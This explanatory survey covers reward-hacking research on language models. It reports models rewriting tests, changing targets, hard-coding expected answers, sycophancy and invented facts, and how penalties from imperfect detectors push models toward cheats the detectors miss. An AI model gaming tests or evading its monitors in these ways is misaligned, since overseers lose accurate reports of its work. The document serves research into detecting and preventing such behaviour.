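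Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an experiment very similar to the test-file example. Models play an arithmetic game in which they combine a set of numbers to reach a target. One file contains the problem and another the test, and the model can edit both. Training rewards any answer that passes the test. A separate check, not used in training, compares the answer with the original problem, so the researchers know exactly when a model has cheated.

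Two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the other six to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to be cheats, before repeating the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate reached 96%, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed near zero.

Each of the two models the researchers examined closely had settled on one way of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the cheats in o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from rewards alone, only ever changed the target number. If a model always rewrites the test, developers have no examples of changed targets to penalise.

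### Cheating in another task

Khalifa and colleagues then tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. They used another language model to flag solutions that simply copied in the expected answers to the visible tests. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version specialised in programming. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 3% after imitation to 17% after reinforcement learning. Copying in answers is a different method from rewriting a test, so the cheating had spread to a new method as well as a new task, though both tasks were programming.

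In some runs in the same paper, the researchers subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever a model cheated in the arithmetic game. Larger penalties led to less cheating on other tasks too. The share of cheats fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% on HumanEval, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset, a harder set of problems. The penalty prevented about two-thirds of the increase on HumanEval, but the rate was still five times that of the original model. The penalty may have stopped the cheating from growing without teaching the model a general rule against it.

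Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, this kind of penalty discourages cheating only on problems that the model sometimes solves honestly. Even with 0.75 subtracted, a cheating answer gets a reward of 0.25, which is more than the zero for an honest failure. If one answer in a group of four cheats and the other three fail, GRPO gives the cheating answer an advantage of +1.73, the same as without the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. If one of the other three answers is an honest solution, the average reward rises to about 0.31 and the cheating answer falls below it.

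Khalifa and colleagues got the best result by removing the cheats from o4-mini's solutions before training the model to imitate them. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the arithmetic problems honestly, more than in any other run. Telling the model in the prompt not to change the tests also reduced cheating quickly, but with the stricter wording the model stopped solving problems altogether.

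In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks. They trained one model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model by exploiting its weaknesses. A second network, the Auditor, learned to recognise these exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The exploits were sycophancy (dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding answers, and gaming code tests.

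When a Hacker was trained only to game code tests, its sycophancy rate also rose, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Neither Hacker received any reward for the fault it had not trained on. But both received a reward for evading the Auditor, which ordinary training does not include, so these figures may overstate how far cheating spreads by accident.

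The researchers then used the Auditor to reduce rewards in ordinary RLHF. They multiplied each answer's reward by Aᵞ, where A is now the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine and γ sets how severe the penalty is. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. The table shows the results for Auditors trained on different faults.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
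|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Sycophancy and padding are closely related. The Auditor trained on length reduced sycophancy by 30 points, nearly as much as the 34-point reduction from the Auditor trained on sycophancy. Code gaming is less closely related to sycophancy. The Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming by only 13 points, while the one trained on code gaming reduced it by 42.

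The ability to detect a fault transfers here, but it can diverge from a model's own tendency to avoid that fault. Of the three faults, code gaming spread most strongly to the others. But when Beigi and colleagues tested Auditors across code gaming and the other faults, the Auditors scored 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fault can therefore spread to a task where the detector built for it barely works.

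### Reward compared with imitation

Some of these models learned to cheat by imitation and others through rewards. Researchers have also studied which method makes behaviour generalise more broadly, usually by measuring useful skills.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) compared versions of LLaMA 7B trained with RLHF to versions trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates example answers. One pair of models was trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested on news articles. Another was trained to follow instructions and tested on instructions unlike those in its training, including some with several steps that built on each other. GPT-4 judged the results.

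The RLHF models did better on every test, whether or not it resembled their training data. But they started from a higher level, and once Kirk and colleagues accounted for that, the results were mixed. Both methods lost about the same amount of quality when moving from Reddit to news. RLHF lost much less on multi-step instructions, which differed most from the training data.

RLHF also made the outputs less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and those from the RLHF model were much more alike in wording and meaning. Strengthening the KL divergence term made them even more alike.

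By 2025 it had become popular to say that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises while reinforcement learning (RL) generalises. Later work has weakened the case for this claim. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that RL mainly restored abilities the model had lost during earlier SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reported that SFT can match or beat RL on unfamiliar tasks, given suitable data.

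Imitation can also appear not to generalise because training stopped too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate 20,480 long solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but had improved little elsewhere and was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

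Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argued that earlier comparisons were also unfair because reinforcement learning typically uses several answers to each question, eight in their case, while imitation uses one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation of one correct answer per question did worse. When imitation used the same number of answers as reinforcement learning, about 138,000, it did as well or slightly better. Most of those answers were wrong, but including the wrong ones helped, perhaps because they contained some correct steps.

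So the advantage of reward seems to come largely from the amount and kind of data it supplies. But most of this evidence concerns reasoning skill. For safety training, *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that imitation made reasoning models safer with some datasets but had little effect, or even a harmful one, with others. Reinforcement learning was more consistent and did less damage to reasoning.

Faults can also grow under reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model trained with much more reinforcement learning, and found substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero on identical tasks. Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen3-8B similarly began cheating on HumanEval only after the reinforcement learning stage.

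### Broader training sets

If a penalty has limited reach, one response is to train on a wider range of cases. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests widening both the decisions a model faces and the contexts in which they arise. New decisions might include whether to help a persuasive user copy the model out of its developer's control, or what to do after a strong argument that its real goal is not the one in its instructions. New contexts would vary the details, length and setting of each scenario, so that the model learns to ignore them. The essay cites as precedent a 2016 project in which training in simulated rooms with widely varying colours, lighting and furniture helped a robot fly in real ones.

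In Hou and colleagues' experiment, it was variety in solution methods that helped. They identified 138 methods in the model's answers to mathematics problems, many of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and more successfully on unfamiliar tasks. Mixing in answers from a stronger model also helped, but only in small amounts. The best share was 30% with one answer per question and 10% with the full set.

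Training repeatedly on a small set of examples can work better than training once on a larger set. With the same batch size and number of training steps, Ren and colleagues got a score of 59.9% on the science questions from 2,500 examples seen eight times, and 46.8% from 20,480 examples seen once. Variety of topic also mattered less than the reasoning shown in the examples. Long worked solutions to a single arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%, compared with 48.3% for short solutions to varied mathematics problems.

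Models that learned from those long solutions also became more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes". Safety dropped much less when the researchers removed the written reasoning from the same training data. The reasoning habits that carried over to science and programming had also carried over to requests the models should have refused.

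The experiments on faults show a similar effect of variety. Redwood's classifiers resisted attacks better after training on more kinds of attack, but the contractors tended to produce borderline cases, and researchers who used different tactics could still construct much more blatant failures. In Beigi and colleagues' study, an Auditor trained on all three faults was almost as good on each as a specialist, but this doesn't show how it would do on a fourth.

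None of these experiments tests the high-stakes decisions the essay discusses, and the essay acknowledges that little research addresses them directly. It also warns that such training could fail if it conflicts with everything else a model has learned. Its extreme example is a system trained for a long time to seek power and then briefly trained to conclude that it is a helpful assistant. The essay suggests that a strong reasoner might decide this conclusion was a mistake.

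## Penalties from a detector that misses some cases

Training produces too many outputs for people to label them all, so developers often use a detector, which is a program or a second model that flags outputs showing the unwanted behaviour. Training then subtracts a penalty from the reward of every flagged output. No detector catches every case, and a form of the behaviour that it misses may still earn the full reward. If so, training pushes the model towards that form and away from the ones the detector catches.

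### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI safety researchers called this problem "nearest unblocked strategy" well before ChatGPT. When a system searches for the action that scores best on some goal and its designers forbid that action, the next-best action is often a close variant, because whatever made the first one score well is still available. For example, a system told to make people happy but forbidden to give them heroin may choose another drug with much the same effect.

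In the early 1980s, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required every fleet to hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to make swapping slower. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile.

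The argument depends on three conditions. First, something must select for reward. Reward-based fine-tuning can do this because it is a kind of search, so the model itself doesn't have to plan. Second, the domain must be too rich for designers to list every variant. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre does what its author wants, because no other square works like the centre. Third, the designers must be unable to define their goal exactly. Chess programs have an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to forbid bad kinds of win one by one. When all three conditions hold, a fix may work only until the system becomes more capable and has more options.

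The argument also assumes that the system learns only the literal content of a prohibition. For example, a cleaning robot might break a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. One reply is that the robot should infer the general rule from these examples and stop breaking vases, just as a child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. Even the first prohibition requires some generalisation, since it has to hold in every room and every light.

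Whether a neural network generalises this way may depend on which rule is simpler. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a learner that favours simple rules will tend to learn the right one. But "don't do what the detector flags" can be as simple as "don't cheat", and it fits the rewards better, because some of the cheating the detector misses earns high reward.

### Random misses and blind spots

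How much a missed case matters depends on whether the detector misses at random. Suppose a cheating answer earns a reward of R, an honest attempt earns h on average, and the detector misses a fraction m of cheats, chosen at random. With a penalty of λ, cheating earns R − (1 − m)λ on average. Honesty therefore pays better when

λ > (R − h) / (1 − m)

If R is 1, h is 0.2 and the detector misses 30% of cheats (m = 0.3), any penalty above about 1.14 is enough. False alarms raise this threshold. If the detector flags a fraction f of honest attempts, the denominator becomes 1 − m − f. With f at 10%, the penalty must exceed about 1.33. If the detector flags honest answers as often as cheats, no penalty works.

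A blind spot is a form of cheating that the detector never flags. It earns R whatever the size of the penalty.

| Penalty λ | Average reward for cheating, 30% missed at random | Reward for cheating in a blind spot | Average reward for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | −6.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The difference between random and systematic misses also appears in the update rule. Suppose all ten answers in a group cheat, the reward R and the penalty λ are both 1, and the detector misses three. The seven caught answers earn 0 and the three missed ones earn 1. Under GRPO, each missed answer gets an advantage of about +1.53 and each caught one about −0.65. If the misses are random, the positive and negative advantages apply to the same kind of answer and cancel out. But if the missed answers share a feature that the others lack,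 training makes answers with that feature more likely and the rest less likely.

Real detectors rarely miss at random, because a program usually gives the same verdict each time it reads the same text. But consistently missing one form of bad output doesn't guarantee failure. Penalising the form the detector catches may also make the missed form less likely, because the two share parameters. Or the model may never produce the missed form, so training can't reward it.

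### A penalty that replaced one cheat with another

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built detectors that miss some cases. In one of their toy tasks, a very small model, SmolLM2-135M, answers questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.0. On questions about colour, the model also earns 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", which stand in for cheating. The detector flags all of these words except "indeed".

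Without a penalty, the trained model often used both "indeed" and "actually". The researchers then set a penalty of 10, so a correct answer earned −8.9 if it contained "actually", 1.1 if it contained only "indeed", which the detector missed, and 1.0 if it contained neither. The model learned to use "indeed" consistently. An extra reward of 0.1 was enough to produce this, although "indeed" was also the more common of the two words to begin with. Before training, 8.0% of answers cheated, and most of those used only "indeed".

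The researchers next trained Qwen3-8B, a larger open model, on the arithmetic game from Khalifa and colleagues, in which a model can cheat by editing the test or the problem. The model first imitated the o4-mini solutions that Khalifa and colleagues had used, and it cheated in 4.7% of answers when reinforcement learning began. The detector caught every answer that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of cheating.

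With no penalty, the model came to use that trick in most of its answers. With the penalty, it stopped using the trick, but another form of cheating rose to about 26% of answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Before reinforcement learning, the detected trick had appeared in 2.0% of answers and this second form in 1.6%. The second form was the most common alternative, and the softmax update tends to shift probability towards common alternatives.

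A developer relying on this detector would have seen no cheating. Ward and colleagues worked out which conventionally trained model such a developer would choose based on training reward and detected cheating. It was a penalised model that cheated in 28% of its answers.

Larger penalties did work better for Khalifa and colleagues, whose check covered every form of cheating in the game. All of their penalties kept cheating below 20%, and the model continued to get better at solving the problems honestly. The size of the penalty matters when the detector covers every form of the fault, but a larger penalty can't make up for a form the detector never flags.

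Ward and colleagues also tested their models on LeetCode, a collection of programming problems, in a version that let models edit the tests. Models trained without a penalty replaced the tests with ones that always pass in 19% of answers, compared with 0.4% for penalised models. But the penalty hardly changed how often models copied the expected results into their code, which isn't possible in the arithmetic game. They did this in 31% of answers without the penalty and 29% with it, up from 9% before reinforcement learning. The penalised figure varied widely across three runs. Still, the penalty's effect seems to have carried over to the same trick in a new task but not to a different trick.

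These results don't show how often penalties fail in practice, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which they would.

### Sending flagged updates to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues' remedy, GRAFT, uses the detector to decide which parameters to update and leaves the reward alone. It works as follows:

1. The researchers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters to each layer, one to keep and one to discard later. In Qwen3-8B, the two sets together add about 0.7% to the model's size.
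2. The model answers questions with both sets switched on. Every answer gets its usual reward, even if the detector flags it.
3. When the detector doesn't flag an answer, training updates both sets.
4. When the detector flags an answer, training updates only the set to be discarded, and doubles the size of that update.
5. Alongside this, the model trains on separate problems that offer no way to cheat, with only the set to be kept switched on.
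6. After training, the researchers delete the other set.

The doubling keeps the total reinforcement of a flagged answer about the same as in ordinary training. Without it, flagged answers would be reinforced less than others, and the detector would again act as a kind of reward. The method also leaves flagged answers out of the average used to calculate advantages. Cheating answers tend to score highly, so including them would raise the average and give the remaining answers mostly negative advantages.

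During training on the arithmetic game, the model cheated in up to 38% of its answers, using the form that the detector caught. Deleting the extra set reduced cheating of all kinds to 1.6%. On a version of the game with no loopholes, the final model's solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. When the researchers updated both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers, so the result depended on which set they updated on each answer.

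In this experiment, the model never adopted the missed forms, probably because the form it was already using kept its full reward and switching would not have increased it. In some of the toy tasks, the model did use missed forms throughout training, but deleting the extra set still removed them. This may be because the deleted set had already made cheating in general more likely, so each missed cheat caused only a small update to the remaining parameters. Ward and colleagues have little direct evidence for this explanation.

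GRAFT can remove a form of cheating that the detector misses only if what the model learns from flagged cheats extends to that form. In a toy task about addition, swapping the words that the detector flagged with those it missed left the final model cheating in about 60% of answers. With GRAFT, a model may also cheat so often during training that it never practises the real task. In another test, the researchers made the detector randomly miss up to 90% of the cheats it would normally catch. GRAFT still led to less cheating than penalties did, but the model often did worse on the task itself.

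### A LeetCode benchmark where penalties worked

Penalties did much better in a benchmark from December 2025. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, with GRPO on 992 LeetCode problems. A correct solution earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5. The prompt included the name of the function that would run the tests, so the model could replace the tests by defining its own function with that name. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09% of answers. It found the loophole in every training run without a penalty, usually after 80 to 100 steps.

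The researchers then subtracted 3 points from every flagged answer and compared several detectors. One used perfect labels. Another used the same labels with enough flipped at random to make them 90% accurate. A third was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and it was about 80% accurate during training.

| Detector behind the penalty | Cheating after training | Runs in which cheating took over |
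|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 3 of 3 |
| Perfect labels | about 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Labels made 90% accurate | 15% | 1 of 3 |
| Probe, about 80% accurate | 0% | 0 of 3 |

The 15% figure is an average of three runs, only one of which failed. Cheating never went above 20% in the benchmark's other penalty runs, even with labels that were only 70% accurate. Three runs per setting are too few to conclude that the 90% accurate labels were worse than the probe, especially since most runs either suppressed cheating completely or failed badly.

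The penalty in the failed run was too small. A caught cheat kept its 0.5 points for formatting and a missed one earned the full 3.5, so cheating earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average. An honest but wrong answer normally earned 0.5. For a problem the model can't solve, the formula above requires a penalty of more than (3.5 − 0.5) / 0.9 ≈ 3.3 points, and slightly more once false alarms are included. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1. They also expected it to damage coding skill more, because each false alarm would take away more points.

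Models trained with perfect labels solved more problems than a model trained on the same problems without the loophole. But models learned less about coding when the detector was less accurate. A false alarm discourages everything in the answer, including sound code. An AI judge used as the detector caught 85% to 95% of cheats but was only about 50% accurate overall. Its penalties still limited cheating but significantly reduced coding performance.

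The researchers also tried screening, which leaves flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. At the same detector accuracy, screening reduced coding performance by about two percentage points less than penalising did. But cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs, compared with one penalty run.

### Why random errors do less harm

The training data for the probe in that benchmark included examples of the cheating it was meant to catch, which developers often don't have. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested less specialised detectors on the LeetCode task, with longer training and ten runs per setting. One detector was a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception. The other was an AI judge, Qwen3 235B, whose instructions described reward hacking in general terms without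 mentioning this loophole.

Before training, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. When either one determined the penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. Labels with random errors prevented cheating and preserved coding skill at least as well, even when they were only 70% accurate. This is close to a direct comparison of random misses with blind spots, and it suggests that a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its performance during training.

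Wong and colleagues use a calculation like the one above to explain why the 90% accurate labels worked. Cheating still earned 0.8 points on average, but by the time it usually began to rise sharply, the model could solve about 35% of the problems. An honest attempt therefore earned about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, where the last term is the points lost to false alarms. A detector and penalty that fail with a weak model can therefore work once the model gets better at the task.

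The judge's accuracy on cheating answers dropped by 43% in the three runs the researchers examined. Three other judges, not used in the training, also became 30% to 34% less accurate. A second judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it would be if the judges' errors were independent. More capable judges stayed more accurate, although all had scored about the same beforehand. Models trained with a stronger judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

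A probe trained on cheats from three earlier runs worked well, as in the first benchmark. But the researchers tested it on an easier set of problems, which by itself reduces cheating. A developer who wants such a probe must also first let a model learn to cheat.

At its strictest threshold, the deception probe caught 13% of cheats and flagged 0.8% of honest answers. At its loosest, it caught 88% and flagged 40%. If these errors were random, the formula would require a penalty about four times as large at the strictest threshold as at the loosest. In the experiments, small or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop cheating, and stronger ones suppressed it more effectively. But with the strongest penalty, which grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, the model stopped solving the problems altogether in 40% of runs.

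Easier problems reduced cheating even without a detector to penalise it. The model could initially solve 20% of the standard problems and 49% of an easier set. Cheating took over in every run on the standard set but in only 60% of runs on the easier one. In the formula, easier problems raise h, the reward for honesty. This should also help against a blind spot, because it narrows the gap between honest and cheating rewards whichever form of cheating the detector misses.

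Wong and colleagues then combined a more capable judge, a looser threshold and easier problems in two other tasks. In one, the model answered patients' medical questions and could earn half credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The combination reduced such agreement by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the half credit, and had no effect on accuracy. In the other, the model wrote short biographies and earned extra reward for detail, which led it to invent facts. The original judge did nothing to prevent this, but the combination reduced the share of biographies with invented facts by 86 points. Similar changes to a probe reduced it by only nine.

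### Repairing the environment

All of these methods leave the loophole open, but developers can instead close it so that cheating earns no reward. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes two forms of cheating that spread to nearly all of one OpenAI model's training environments. Both became rare after staff fixed the bugs that allowed them. In a separate experiment, OpenAI found that penalising signs of misconduct in a model's visible reasoning reduced those signs much more than it reduced the misconduct itself.

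Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more systematic effort for two large models, one with about a trillion parameters. Many of their training tasks were to fix a bug in an old version of a public program. In early experiments, models sometimes looked up the published fix instead of working it out. Xiaomi removed leftover files that could reveal the solution, deleted later versions from each project's history and cut off access to the wider internet.

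They then had an AI agent attack the repaired environments. It found many ways to cheat that nobody had seen during training. The engineers closed those and ran the agent again, repeating this until it couldn't find a working exploit in any environment. Regular audits during training led to further repairs. When a grading model confirmed that an answer relied on cheating, the engineers set its reward to zero.

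Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of outputs throughout training for both models. This figure excludes any form of cheating that Xiaomi's checks don't recognise, a weakness it shares with the detected cheating rate in Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game. Xiaomi combined the repairs with the zeroed rewards and with earlier training on corrected examples of cheating, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

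One advantage of a repair over a penalty is that it can block forms of cheating that nobody has thought of. A model without internet access, for example, can't download a published fix by any method, including methods a detector would miss. But a person or an agent has to find the loophole first. Repair is also harder when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, with or without a detector's penalty added, because the flaws in such a reward usually can't be traced to a single bug.

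## What happens when a learned reward is optimised too far

A reward model makes errors throughout the range of text it can score. Most do little harm until training makes the outputs it overrates more likely. If training continues long enough, true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model keeps improving only on its training data. An over-optimised policy can score highly even on prompts it has never seen, because the failure to generalise is in the reward model.

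### Selection and drift

Part of the gap between score and quality comes from selection. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores four points above average is then, on average, only two points better than average, because the top scorers include lucky answers as well as good ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error, with both score and quality counted from their averages:

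expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

Under this rule, quality lags behind the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall in quality mainly to drift, in which training moves the policy outside the range of outputs in the comparisons the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself. The policy can then write answers far longer than any in the comparisons. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments, even when a short answer would have been better.

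### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring this effect with human judges would take very many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work. They called it the "gold" model and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold model's score.

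They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, without any change to the policy's parameters. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward was

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

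Here α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. (This β is not the constant in the DPO loss.) To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative, α − β log d − β, to zero. This gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at the peak is β times this distance. The gain returns to zero when log d = α/β, where d is always about 2.7 times its value at the peak. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.4.

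| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The small reward models' own scores kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. A developer who watched only those scores would see steady progress in every row of the table.

For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at α/(2β) and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions on a run with n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning required much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

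In these experiments, a KL penalty helped only in the way that stopping early would. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The experiments also leave out one source of error, the difference between the labels people give and what they want, because the gold model defines what is good.

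### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model in reinforcement learning, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The peak depends exponentially on β, so small changes in β can move it a long way. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.8 to 3.1.

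With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

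√min(log M, K)

Optimising against a learned reward can be modelled as picking the best of many random values. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of log n. The number of comparisons used to train the reward model, M, limits how many answers it can rank, and the KL budget, K, limits how selectively the policy can choose among them. K should therefore grow with log M. A smaller budget leaves some of what the reward model has learned unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

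Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, though log M without the square root fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy, so the rule is less certain for reinforcement learning. If it holds there, adding more data of the same kind improves results slowly, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

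New comparisons may help more if they cover the policy's latest outputs. Suppose developers divide a training run into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' formula gives a total gain of

d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to about 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail if the rounds are too short.

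### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

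Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the result is weak evidence for the formula's exact form.

Preferred summaries became less probable during this training, as in the squeezing experiments. As their probability fell, win rates improved at first and declined only later. A fall in the probability of preferred replies therefore does not always mean that DPO is going wrong.

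### What a KL limit can miss

A KL term relies on the reward model being roughly right about outputs close to the starting policy's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the KL term can fail as a restraint if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than exponentially with the error's size.

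Suppose a policy behaves as before 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time gives an answer that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. The average reward rises by 10, but average quality hardly changes. If the starting policy gave such answers with probability q, the KL divergence is about

0.01 × log(0.01 / q)

With a heavy tail, where the probability of an error above t points is 1/t³, q is one in a billion and the KL divergence is only about 0.16. If the policy instead gave an answer overrated by a million points once in every 100,000 answers, the average reward would again rise by 10, but the KL divergence would be 0.0003. With a light tail, where the probability is e^−t, the KL divergence is about 10 in both cases.

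Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the KL term can raise true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best example they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

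Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in an output's probability. In the heavy-tailed example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, so the more extreme exploit now receives a larger penalty. In their experiments, the Rényi term kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL term did.

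Another alternative is to penalise large gradients. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and reported that the penalty led to higher win rates than a KL term, with the clearest advantage when the reward model was weak.

### More accurate judges and more capable policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, but this can be misleading. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used the judges' verdicts to train other models to write. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others answered immediately. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold judge.

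The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the immediate judges did on stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher gold ratings. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. The accuracy test used a fixed set of human stories, but training depends on how the judge rates the policy's own stories, which keep changing. Larger judges generally did better, even when they were larger than the policy.

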